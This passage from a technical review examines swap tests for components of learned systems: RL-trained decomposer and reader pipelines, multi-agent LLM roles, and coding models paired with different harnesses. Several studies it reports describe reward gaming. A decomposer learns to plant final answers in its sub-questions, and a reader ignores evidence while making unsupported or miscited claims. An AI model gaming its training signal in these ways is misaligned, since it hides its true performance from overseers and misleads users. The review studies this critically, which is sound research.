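| Accuracy with unrelated passages | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| **Decomposer pipeline:** accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Sub-questions containing an answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
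| Accuracy without passages | 5.0% | 8.0% |

### How much of the gain depended on planted answers

Reinforcement learning raised the decomposer pipeline's accuracy by 31.0 points without the anchor and by 5.7 points with it. Cao and colleagues report that the anchor removed an average of 86% of the gain across three seeds, with a spread of 19 points. Calculating the reduction from the two average gains gives 82% instead, because the average of three ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent learning was the decomposer doing the solver's job.

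This inference assumes that the anchor lowers accuracy only by preventing planted answers. If so, accuracy should fall steadily as the anchor gets stronger and planting becomes rarer. Planting did become rarer almost steadily, but accuracy fell at λ from 0.1 to 0.5 and then partly recovered, to 35%, at λ = 1. Unless the dip was chance, something besides the loss of planted answers must have lowered accuracy in the middle of the range. The penalty itself is a likely cause, since it applies to any change in the role prompt's effect, including harmless ones. Cao and colleagues suggest instead that only a strong anchor makes the decomposer commit to a legitimate strategy. Under either explanation, accuracy at a given λ depends partly on how training went, and not only on how much the pipeline could have learned without planting answers.

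The recovery to 35% also shows how uncertain the 86% figure is, because the same setting, λ = 1, gave 29.7% in the main comparison. From a starting accuracy of 24%, a final accuracy of 35% would mean about 65% of the gain had vanished. With 200 test questions, each measurement has a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone.

The reader pipeline's results vary even more. In the test of different anchor strengths, the reader without an anchor had an accuracy of 34% and followed the replaced evidence 75% of the time, compared with 44.7% and 58.9% in the main table. A weak anchor gave 41% accuracy, which is 7 points above the no-anchor result in the same test but about 4 points below the one in the main table, so it isn't clear whether a weak anchor reduces the reader's accuracy.

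Cao and colleagues also examined the parameter updates. Without the anchor, successive updates to the decomposer pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36. The anchor reduced this to 0.07, close to the value for random directions. They take this to mean that little legitimate learning was left once planting was blocked, but a penalty that disrupted all learning would have the same effect. The anchored updates also had almost no component along a "drift direction", defined as the average unanchored update while drift was fastest. That average includes any useful learning from the same period, so the result doesn't show whether the anchor blocked only drift or useful learning as well.

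A more direct test, without a second training run, would be to replace every planted answer in the trained pipeline's messages with the proper "#1" and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Passing a swap test without doing the job

A component can do its job and still not be replaceable. The camera module that adds 3 mm to the height of slippery objects would pass a role probe that allowed errors of 5 mm, but a replacement might fail because the controller relies on the added 3 mm as a signal.

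The decomposer pipeline suggests the opposite case. If the decomposer puts the final answer in its sub-questions, any solver that can copy should score as well as the original and pass a swap test. The test would not show whether the new solver can answer a real sub-question. Replacing the decomposer with one that follows its instructions would probably fail, because the weak solver would have to answer the sub-questions itself. An engineer who looked only at the swaps might conclude that the solver was a separate component and the decomposer was not, although the decomposer caused both results.

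These are inferences, because Cao and colleagues did not swap either component. They conjecture that gains from drift may not carry over to new downstream components. Gains from planted final answers seem likely to carry over, at least to a new solver that copies reliably.

Similarly, if a reader doesn't use its passages, any retriever should pass a swap test. Swapping in a broken donor, such as the unrelated passages in the table above, reveals this problem. Those passages reduced the unanchored reader's accuracy from 44.7% to 18.7%, so it partly used what the retriever gave it. The anchored reader's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 3.0%.

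The reader often ignores contradictory passages, yet it also does badly with unrelated ones. One possible explanation is that a passage on the right topic cues the reader to answer, even when the answer comes from memory. When the passage is unrelated, the reader may say that the evidence is missing, as instructed, which counts as a wrong answer. The table shows what each kind of reader would do if an engineer replaced the retriever.

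| Replacement returns | Reader uses the passage | Reader uses only memory | Reader needs a passage as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better passages | Score rises | No change | Little change |
| False passages on the right topic | Score falls | No change | Little change |
| Unrelated passages | Score falls | No change | Score falls |

A retriever swap therefore needs two broken donors, one that returns unrelated text and one that returns relevant text with the wrong facts.

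### Other components that fell idle

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found a reader that relied even less on its evidence. They trained a model to search medical sources and answer exam questions, then replaced everything it retrieved with results for other questions.

| Training | Accuracy | With unrelated evidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 8.4 points |
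| Reinforcement learning on the answer | 74.6% | 69.4% | 5.2 points |
| Reinforcement learning on the answer and its evidence | 75.1% | 58.5% | 16.6 points |

With a tolerance of 6 points, a retriever that returned only irrelevant text would count as a drop-in replacement in the second row. The same model also made more claims that lacked a citation or cited a source that didn't support them, at 31.8% compared with 16.5% after supervised training alone.

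In the third row, the model earned credit for a correct answer only if every claim in its explanation followed from a source it cited. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7% without reducing accuracy, so the trade-off in the two pipelines above is not inevitable. However, a single model did both the searching and the answering, so this is evidence about how a trained model uses a fixed retriever rather than about two components trained together.

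Ignoring a bad component can be the right response. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) describes a model trained with a search engine that returned random passages. The model quickly learned to avoid searching and averaged 24.1% on seven question sets, compared with 43.0% for a model trained with the best search engine in the study. Any new search engine would probably pass a swap test with the first model, because the model would seldom call it.

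Models trained with working search engines used them but showed little sign of fitting a particular one. On one set of multi-step questions, a model trained with keyword search scored 28.0% with that engine and 42.4% with a neural one. A model trained with the neural engine scored 31.2% with keyword search and 42.4% with the neural engine. The interaction contrast is 28.0 + 42.4 − 42.4 − 31.2 = −3.2 points, and neither model outscored the other on the engine it was trained with. However, the engines stayed fixed while the models trained.

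A component can also become idle because of a flaw in the training method. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a system in which one agent plans a solution to a mathematics problem and another carries out the reasoning. After joint reinforcement learning, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or copied the plan. The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking attention to its message and recording how much the next agent's predictions changed. The reasoning agent's influence had fallen well below the planner's, although both had contributed substantially before training.

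They traced part of the problem to a formula that divides each attempt's training signal by its number of turns. If two attempts earn the same reward and each turn would otherwise have the same effect, a turn in a two-turn attempt counts twice as much as one in a four-turn attempt. Training therefore favours short attempts, which an agent that contributes nothing tends to produce. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Accuracy fell only from 75.0% to 74.4% during the original training, so it was almost impossible to tell from the final score that one agent had stopped working.

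### Swapping a trained reranker and generator

Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, replaced components after joint training. Their system has a reranker, which picks the most relevant of the retrieved documents, and a generator, which writes the answer. They trained both on whether the answer was correct, then replaced each with its version from before this training. The table's columns are four question sets.

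| Reranker and generator | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained | 71.26% | 72.49% | 81.00% | 58.26% |
| Original reranker, trained generator | 70.12% | 69.77% | 80.76% | 56.05% |
| Trained reranker, original generator | 66.26% | 62.46% | 75.00% | 50.00% |
| Both original | 65.83% | 63.21% | 74.97% | 49.72% |
| Interaction contrast, D | 0.71 | 3.47 | 0.21 | 1.93 |

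Replacing the trained reranker lowers the score by 0.2 to 2.7 points, so the reranker would pass a swap test with a tolerance of 3 points. Replacing the generator lowers the score by 5 to 10 points. Song and colleagues suggest that joint training taught the generator to rely less on the reranker.

The reported results suggest the opposite. With the original generator, replacing the original reranker with the trained one changes the score by −0.75 to +0.43 points. With the trained generator, the same replacement adds 0.24 to 2.72 points, and the effect is more positive on all four question sets. The reranker passes mainly because the two versions perform similarly with either generator, although joint training slightly increased the difference. The positive values of D are weak evidence of co-adaptation. Those for Natural Questions and 2Wiki are a little over twice the standard error estimated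 from the number of questions, while the other two could easily be due to chance.

A test with shuffled documents supports this reading. Putting the selected documents in random order lowered the trained generator's score by 0.2 to 0.4 points and the original generator's score by 0.2 to 1.0 points, so neither depended much on the order.

### Exchanging roles instead of versions

Two other studies report large drops in performance after an exchange, but they swapped the agents' roles. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to find paths through a grid. One writes and runs search programs, and the other checks the results and chooses the moves. Together they succeeded 96% of the time. When the researchers swapped the models' roles, success fell to 6%, about the same as for a single untrained model.

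This is strong evidence that the models had specialised, but we can infer little from it about replaceability. Installing the robot's controller in place of the camera module would also fail, even if both followed their contracts perfectly. The task didn't require specialisation, since a version that used the same trained weights for both roles also reached 96%.

The researchers also trained the two models separately and then combined them, and this pair reached only 16%, so joint training had taught the models something important. That could have been a private code, or it could have been how to work with a partner, which the separately trained models had never practised.

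In *MAS-OPD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exchanged the roles of a model that writes code and one that writes tests for it. Every trained pair lost accuracy, while an untrained pair lost none. Zhong and colleagues take the untrained result as evidence that mismatched prompts did not cause the losses. But both roles start from the same base model, so exchanging them before training changes nothing, whether or not mismatched prompts caused the losses in the trained pairs.

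Their training method uses a contrast similar to Role Anchor's, but for a different purpose. A larger teacher model scores each token twice, once under the agent's own role and once under its partner's, and training rewards tokens that fit the agent's own role better than its partner's. Raising the weight on this term from zero to the recommended value increased the loss from exchanging roles by 3.80 points, and quadrupling that value added another 1.22. The coding model's accuracy when working alone hardly changed. A stronger division of labour can therefore increase the loss from exchanging roles without any private code.

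Measuring replaceability requires a donor model from the same role in another training run. Zhong and colleagues trained their system with five random seeds, which would be enough for a cross-play table pairing the coding model from one run with the testing model from another. Running the role probes on each pair would also show whether a pair that passed was dividing the work as intended or one model was doing most of it.

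## Language models and the tools they were trained with

A coding agent has two main components, a language model and a harness. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, context and feedback. It writes the text that the model reads, interprets the reply as an action such as editing a file, carries out the action and returns the result. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, write the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s as

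Π(a | s) = Σ π(y | c(s)), summed over all replies y for which d(y) = a.

Here c turns the situation into text, π is the model's probability of giving reply y to that text, and d turns the reply into an action. Both c and d belong to the harness, so changing the harness can change how a frozen model behaves.

Coding agents are a practical test case because developers often train a model in one harness and users run it in another. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) points out that four public training sets consist entirely of sessions from one harness, OpenHands, whereas users choose a harness for its cost, licence or privacy. The swaps are also easy to score, because SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in most of these studies, uses hidden tests to check whether an agent has resolved each of 500 real software issues.

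### Moving a trained model to another harness

Thangarajah and colleagues ran four fine-tuned models in four harnesses. One of them, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, had trained on OpenHands sessions. It solved 49.7% of the tasks in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that accepts only shell commands. This 29.3-point drop overstates the co-adaptation from fine-tuning, because the base model also scored lower in mini-SWE-agent (14.0%, against 25.2% in OpenHands). Subtracting the base model's 11.2-point drop leaves an interaction contrast of 18.1 points.

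The table gives the points that fine-tuning added in each harness, for this model and another that trained on OpenHands sessions.

| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |

SWE-Lego also scored lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, at 37.6% against 52.6%. But its training improved its score more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, the harness it was trained in, so the lower score is not evidence of co-adaptation. The loss in OpenCode occurred because OpenCode could not parse the format of the model's tool calls, so most attempts contained no valid action. A small translator between the two might fix this, in which case the harness could be replaced by adding an adapter. The exact sizes of the training gains are uncertain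 because Thangarajah and colleagues took most of the OpenHands scores from published reports but ran the other harnesses themselves.

They attribute much of the gap between harnesses to planning habits a model learns in training. When they had two of the models write a plan first, scores rose by about 2 points, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

Mu and colleagues isolated the effect of presentation. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on simple web tasks, then reversed the order of the fields in the text it read, such as the instruction and the state of the page. The contents, the available actions and the rewards stayed the same, so the best action in every situation did too. Success fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Showing the menu of actions as a list made almost no difference (86.0%), while reassigning the codes that stood for the actions lowered success to between 57% and 68%.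 All these changes are reversible, like the recoding T in the robot example. A few lines of code could restore the field order, but the frozen model had not learned to do so.

### Training a model while its tools evolve

In these studies the harness stayed fixed while the model trained. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) changed both. Its method, HarnessAdapt-RL, starts with a 9-billion-parameter model and a plain harness based on mini-SWE-agent. The model learns by reinforcement learning on 1,058 repair tasks, in two passes. At the start of each pass, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads recent attempts and proposes new tools or hooks (short automatic messages triggered by events such as a failed test). A change stays only if it raises the share of attempts that succeed or the share usable for training, without lowering the other.

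The first pass produced seven tools and four hooks, mostly for reading, searching and editing files without filling the context. Later in training the model tested its repairs less often, so GPT-5.6 Sol made the tool that prepares repairs for submission run related tests automatically. The final harness had eight tools and five hooks, and shell commands remained available.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same base model in the plain harness only. Both models received written hints during training but not during the tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in each harness. Multilingual and Pro are other benchmarks of the same kind.

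| Benchmark | Plain-trained model, plain harness | Plain-trained model, evolved harness | Co-trained model, plain harness | Co-trained model, evolved harness | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 52.2 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 2.8 |
| Multilingual | 28.0 | 33.3 | 29.6 | 37.3 | 2.4 |
| Pro | 34.6 | 36.9 | 35.0 | 39.7 | 2.4 |

On Verified, removing the evolved tools lowered the co-trained model's score by 4.8 points, from 57.6 to 52.8. Giving the same tools to the other model, which had never used them, raised its score by 2.0 points, from 52.2 to 54.2. So 2.0 of the 4.8 points reflect the tools' usefulness to both models rather than the co-trained model's dependence on its training partner. The remaining 2.8 points are the contrast. General usefulness accounts for 5.3 of the 7.7 points on Multilingual and 2.3 of the 4.7 on Pro.

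The co-trained model also did no worse than the other model in the plain harness (52.8% against 52.2% on Verified). Automatic testing had given it an obvious way to become dependent, since a model that had stopped checking its own work should do worse when the harness no longer checks for it. However, the comparison model had also come to test less, although its harness never ran tests automatically. The results look more like practice with a useful set of tools than like a private code, because the co-trained model gained points with the harness it was trained with without losing any in the plain one.

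Over all 1,442 tasks, the contrast is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 4.2. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Tang and colleagues trained each configuration once and tested the same trained models three times. They acknowledge that another training run, or another search for tools, could give different results. The effect is small enough that modest variation between runs could change its size considerably or remove it.

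They also tested replacement after retraining, by keeping the final harness fixed and training a new model in it from the same starting point. The new model scored 56.8% on Verified, 38.3% on Multilingual and 38.9% on Pro, within 1 point of the co-trained model on all three. The harness had evolved in response to one model's mistakes, but it worked about as well for another model trained with it. The two models may well make similar mistakes, though, because they share a base model and the same kind of hints. A harness that GPT-5.6 Sol had developed by observing only the untrained model did somewhat worse, at 55.2%, 33.0% and 37.0%.

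Running the whole process twice and swapping the resulting harnesses would be closer to cross-play. Both harnesses would then have a full set of tools, whereas the comparison above is between a full set and a plain shell.

### Training in several harnesses at once

If a model fits one harness too closely, a possible remedy is to train it in several. Thangarajah and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, which was trained on sessions in many formats. It scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

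In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled study with an 8-billion-parameter model. They collected 5,543 attempts in four harnesses (Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent) and used them to train two versions of the model from the same starting point. Training for the first version compared attempts at the same task within one harness. Training for the second compared them across all four, so that version could also learn from tasks where all attempts succeeded in one harness and all failed in another.

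The first version gained an average of 0.48 percentage points across the four training harnesses, and the second gained 0.77. In a fifth harness that was not used to train either version, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. The choice of harness made a much larger difference. Average scores across six versions of the model ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, a spread of 7.13 points.

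Training produced hardly any gain, so these results don't show that gains failed to transfer. Even the 0.77-point improvement has a 99% interval from −0.21 to +1.75, after a correction for several comparisons. Scores this close to zero also leave little room for differences between them. The 7.13-point spread mostly shows that some harnesses suit this small model much better than others. It doesn't show that training tied the model to particular harnesses, because the average includes the model before any of this training.

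### Why an interval that includes zero is not a pass

The intervals for the changes in the unseen harness include zero, but also modest gains and losses. Le and colleagues say their results "do not establish equivalence" between the two ways of training.

Equivalence requires the whole interval to lie between −ε and +ε, where ε is the same tolerance as in a swap test. With a 90% interval, this is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss larger than ε and the other to rule out a gain larger than ε. A drop-in replacement only has to pass the first test, because it is acceptable for the donor to be better.

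In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) applied this method to three harnesses on up to 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four of their comparisons cover every possible outcome for ε = 5 points.

| Comparison | Difference in points (90% interval) | Includes zero | Entirely within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code minus OpenCode, with Qwen3.6-35B | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | Yes | No |
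| mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode, with Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | No | Yes |
| mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode, with Qwen3.8-27B | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) | No | No |

The first comparison would often be reported as "no significant difference", but Claude Code could be ahead by 6 points. The difference in the third is probably real, but too small to matter to someone with a tolerance of 5 points.

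ε also has to suit the size of the scores. In the unseen harness, the two versions that Le and colleagues trained differed by 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to +1.02. The whole interval is well within 2 points, but these models solved only about 6% of tasks in the training harnesses, so a difference of 1 point would be about a sixth of the score.

### Testing every model in every harness

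The contrast can be large even when nobody has trained the model and harness together. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) started with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. It solved 8.3% of SWE-bench Verified in R2E-Gym, an elaborate harness, and 37.2% in Leaf, a simpler harness they wrote. A much larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 66.5% in both. The contrast is 37.2 + 66.5 − 8.3 − 66.5 = 28.9 points, ten times the contrast for the co-trained model and tools.

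In R2E-Gym, the compact model mainly struggled to finish. That harness requires a special action to submit the work, and about 96% of the model's attempts reached the turn limit, often without submitting. Leaf instead ends the session as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model may also have seen tools like Leaf's during its original training, but the model's public documentation isn't enough to tell whether it did. Without knowing a model's training history, researchers can't tell from a comparison of harnesses whether it did worse in one because the harness was unfamiliar or because it has trouble following complicated rules.

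*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three models in six harnesses on the same 100 tasks. The table shows how many tasks each pairing solved.

| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 |

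Devstral-Small is the only one of the three models whose developers are known to have worked with the makers of a tool, OpenHands. It did best in OpenHands, completing 10 more tasks than in OpenCode, whereas GLM completed 9 fewer. The advantage of OpenHands over OpenCode was thus 19 tasks greater for Devstral-Small than for GLM, and it was 8 tasks greater than for Qwen. Both differences are in the direction that a training partnership would produce. But with one attempt per task, chance could move either difference by up to about 10 tasks, so only the comparison with GLM is much evidence of an effect.

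The largest contrast in the table comes from models and tools that are not known to have been trained together. Qwen solved 63 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in SWE-agent, while GLM solved 42 and 51, for a contrast of 63 + 51 − 22 − 42 = 50 points. In 95% of its failures in SWE-agent, Qwen got stuck, repeated itself or ran out of budget. Someone who saw only the contrast might mistake it for extreme co-adaptation.

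Liu and Han found much smaller differences. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness typically changed 13% of the outcomes, as did rerunning the same agent. Swapping the model changed 26%. The two studies are easier to reconcile without the more unusual harnesses, AutoCodeRover and Agentless, which follow more rigid procedures and were tested in versions that lacked some of their usual testing steps. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved between 57 and 63 tasks in each of OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent.

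Liu and Han did find some clear effects, but their direction depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. OpenCode probably trailed with Qwen because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length. This ended 34 of Qwen's attempts, 33 of which failed. An advantage for a model and harness from the same company would be least surprising with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Code, which both come from Anthropic. Claude Code led by about 2 points, which was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

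Harnesses with similar success rates can also differ greatly in how many tokens they use and how they fail. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Swapping the harness changed the success rate by 0 to 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose. The type of failure depended more on the harness than on the model. Goose tended to stop when stuck, whereas the OpenHands version more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns. A harness that passes a swap test on accuracy may still be an unacceptable replacement if the user has to pay for the extra tokens or check its solutions for errors.

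Studies outside coding also find that a harness's effect depends on the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which uses a benchmark for general assistants, estimates that one harness helped the reference model (+1.29) and hurt Claude Haiku (1.29 − 2.13 = −0.84). In one of the tasks in *MedicalHarness* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did best in Claude Code, not in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. For agents that answer questions about long videos, *MoHA* (2026) reports that adding an overview tool raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 21.9 points and lowered GPT-5.5's by 6.2.

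### A harness that suits every model and one that suits its partner

Mu and colleagues split the score of model i in harness j into two parts:

J(i, j) = C(j) − M(i, j).

The ceiling, C, is the best score that any model could reach in the harness. The mismatch, M, is what this particular model loses through its own choices. (Their score includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model.) Like differences in component quality, the ceilings cancel in the interaction contrast, so

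D = M(1, 2) + M(2, 1) − M(1, 1) − M(2, 2).

A harness that raises the ceiling can therefore help every model without affecting D. To tell whether a harness suits models in general or only its partner, an experimenter has to compare the partner's gain with the gains of models that have never used the harness.

| Change of harness | Gain for its partner | Gain for other models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness to one searched with GPT-5.3-Codex | +8.4 | +3.8 to +23.3 |
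| Plain harness to the one evolved by HarnessAdapt-RL (Verified) | +4.8 | +2.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent to Leaf, after training in Leaf | +5.1 | −4.4 |

The first row comes from *MemoHarness* (2026). An automatic search improved the harness using GPT-5.3-Codex. The improved harness then helped every other model in the study, some of them more than GPT-5.3-Codex, so there is no sign of a special fit to that model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) similarly reports that a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8%. *Harness^2* (2026) reports that a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash added 17.3 points to GLM-5's score on coding tasks but only 0.3 to Gemini 3.7 Flash's. A harness fitted to the Gemini family would have helped Gemini 3.7 Flash more.

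Some of these general improvements remove an obstacle that all the models share. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a package of changes that shortens old tool results when the context fills up and interrupts repeated failures. With a small context window, the package raised the number of tasks one model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, and it helped three other models without any adjustment. With a much larger window, it made little difference to the first model's score on this benchmark. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends building in features that help every family of models, such as showing exactly what an edit changed, and adapting the rest to the preferences each family acquired in training.

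The last row of the table shows the clearest fit to a partner. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in Leaf, then tested it in mini-SWE-agent, which was not used in that training. Its score rose from 39.4% to 61.5% in Leaf and from 43.8% to 56.4% in mini-SWE-agent. More than half of the 22.1-point gain in Leaf carried over, and the remaining 9.5 points are the contrast. The model did better in mini-SWE-agent before training and in Leaf afterward, a reversal that rescaling the scores cannot remove.

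Further training can remove much of a mismatch. Mu and colleagues moved a trained model to a harness that let it make two clicks at once. The ceiling rose slightly, but the frozen model's mismatch rose about ten times as much, so the model scored lower. After further training in the new harness, it beat both its earlier score and a copy trained for just as long in the old one. In total, they retrained models after nine swaps that had lowered the frozen model's score. The retrained model beat the original pair in the seven cases where the new harness had a higher ceiling, and gained nothing in the other two. All nine swaps would have failed a test with a frozen model, and rejecting them would have been right for users who cannot retrain the model.

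These tasks were small enough to calculate the ceilings exactly. For five real coding harnesses, Mu and colleagues instead used a stronger model's choices to approximate the best possible ones. Their estimates of ceiling minus mismatch ranked the harnesses in the same order as their measured accuracy, but the top two estimates were 0.297 and 0.296, so the correct order of that pair was largely luck.

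## What the tests can establish about the system as a whole

A swap test scores particular donors in a particular system. Engineers and safety researchers often want to know, more broadly, whether the system consists of separate parts or has become one learned system whose parts exist only on the diagram. Two arguments try to answer this from test results, but both conclude more than the results support.

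### From working donors to separate parts

1. The system keeps its score, within the tolerance ε, when donors replace one of its components.
2. Donors can succeed only if the remaining components use messages as the contract states, so the contract holds.
3. Components that depend on each other only through a contract are separate.

Therefore, the parts are separate.

Premise 1 is a measurement, and most of the problems are with premise 2. Bagheri defines the exact conditions for a contract to hold. Let s be the fact a message should convey, such as the object's position, and Z_s the set of all valid messages for that fact. Let c be anything else the receiver gets, such as an instruction about where to put the object, and F(s, c) the correct result. The sender must turn every permitted input with fact s into some message in Z_s. The receiver must produce F(s, c) for every message in Z_s and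 every permitted c. If both conditions hold, any sender works with any receiver. A swap test, however, tries only the messages a few donors happen to send.

In one of Bagheri's experiments, eight networks exchanged messages in all 56 possible directions and got all 7,168 answers right. With simple hand-made messages that had the same intended meaning, accuracy fell to 93.75%. In another experiment, randomising a part of each message that should not have affected its meaning tripled the receivers' error, although exchanging that part between natural messages made almost no difference. Bagheri had not established that the artificial messages were valid, so these results don't prove a breach of contract. They do show that a perfect score on natural messages doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on other messages.

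A donor that resembles the original may share its private code. If each training run picks one of k codes at random, the probability that n donors all match the original by chance is (1/k)ⁿ, which is one in eight for three donors and a one-bit code. This formula assumes that the donors are independent, but three later versions of the same camera module would probably all inherit its 2 cm offset. Testing a hundred such versions would provide little more evidence than testing one.

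Shared pretraining can have the same effect across a whole industry, just as a common starting policy probably helped the driving agents cooperate without a written contract. If a test passes with donors that share pretraining, the result is useful to an engineer who will only install donors with that background. It doesn't show that the contract is complete, because the shared pretraining may have made up for what the contract leaves out.

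Tests can also miss rare inputs. If 1% of objects are slippery, a test of 100 randomly chosen grasps has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them, and a 95% chance of including at least one takes about 300 grasps. Even then, a single failure would hardly change the score. A better test includes enough slippery, shiny and half-hidden objects to score each group separately.

In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), one network splits a programming problem into subgoals, and another writes code for each. The researchers trained the splitter on the code writer's success but left out a second loss that kept the subgoals close to reference ones. Accuracy on one set of training tasks still rose to 58–60%, but the subgoals became degenerate and the improvement did not transfer to new tasks.

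Developers can also train a system to pass the test. Suppose swaps fail, so they train the controller with five camera modules in rotation. The controller may learn to use positions in metres, as they hope, or it may learn to recognise each module by its pattern of jitter and correct for that module's offset. Either way it passes with the five modules, but a controller that has memorised five offsets will probably fail with a sixth.

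Some donors must therefore come from outside the training, ideally from people who build them later. Bagheri tried this with image networks, training ten of one type first and ten of another type later to the same contract, without access to the earlier ones. Across 200 pairings, the average score on a normalised scale was about 0.02 lower than with a calculated reference message, within the tolerance of 0.03. This result is stronger than a pass with sibling donors. But the tolerance applied only to the average, so individual pairings could have fallen outside it. Bagheri had also amended the test plan after looking at a trial pair.

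Premise 3 also has a problem, because components can affect each other outside the declared interface. Kästner and colleagues describe a house in which separate controllers run the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows. Each controller could meet its specification and accept a replacement while warm air from the heater still drifted past the fan and out of the window. Similarly, the robot's arm could block its camera, so a new arm controller that reached from a different side would change the camera module's input. Schuler and colleagues note that their proposed contracts make the declared interface checkable, but not all the reasoning that follows from it.

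The argument does support the narrower conclusion that donors from a stated source work in this system on inputs like those tested. If one of these donors came from an independent team and the test covered rare inputs, the result is good evidence that the contract is sufficient in practice.

### From failing donors to one learned system

1. Donors lower the score by more than ε.
2. The donors do the component's job as well as the original did.
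3. The other components must therefore depend on something peculiar to the original.
4. Components that depend on each other in this way form one learned system.

Premise 2 is often false. The peg-in-hole controllers had trained separately, yet donor quality alone lowered one system's score by up to 59 points. A donor can also be very capable in general but bad at the specific job. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) tested 81 combinations of language models in a question-answering system with two roles, a planner and a solver with search tools. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on its own, was the worst planner because it often answered from memory instead of handing the question to the solver. Accuracy was 31.71% with Opus in both roles and 74.27% with a small model, Ministral 3 8B, as the planner and Opus as the solver. Replacing the small planner with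 Opus lowers accuracy by about 43 points, even though nobody had trained the two models together for this system.

Premise 3 does not follow, because of format errors. Kästner and colleagues describe two blog plugins, one that looks for "[:weather:]" and one that looks for ":]". If the plugin that looks for ":]" runs first, it ruins the weather code. Neither plugin learned anything from the other, and running them in the opposite order fixes the problem.

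Unfamiliar inputs can also cause a failure without any private code, as the augmented starts in Overcooked showed.

Sometimes the mismatch is an artefact of the comparison. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model searches for evidence and another answers from it. The researchers combined versions from different stages of training and counted only the cases in which the search had succeeded. Evidence from searchers later in training seemed harder to use, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for which questions were included. A better searcher probably succeeds on harder questions, so the answering model is tested on those too and looks worse.

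The result of a swap test also depends on how the swap is done. *No Free Swap* (2026), a study of layers inside language models, distinguishes replacing one layer with another from making two layers trade places. The same layers can look compatible under one procedure and incompatible under the other, so a report that a swap failed is incomplete unless it describes the procedure.

Premise 4 can fail even when the other three are true. A key opens its own lock and no other, so a swap matrix of keys and locks would have the largest possible interaction contrast. But the key and the lock have different jobs, and a locksmith can inspect either one and cut a new key to fit. The same goes for the sensor and brake controller with a private one-bit code, since the sensor still does all the sensing and the brake controller all the braking.

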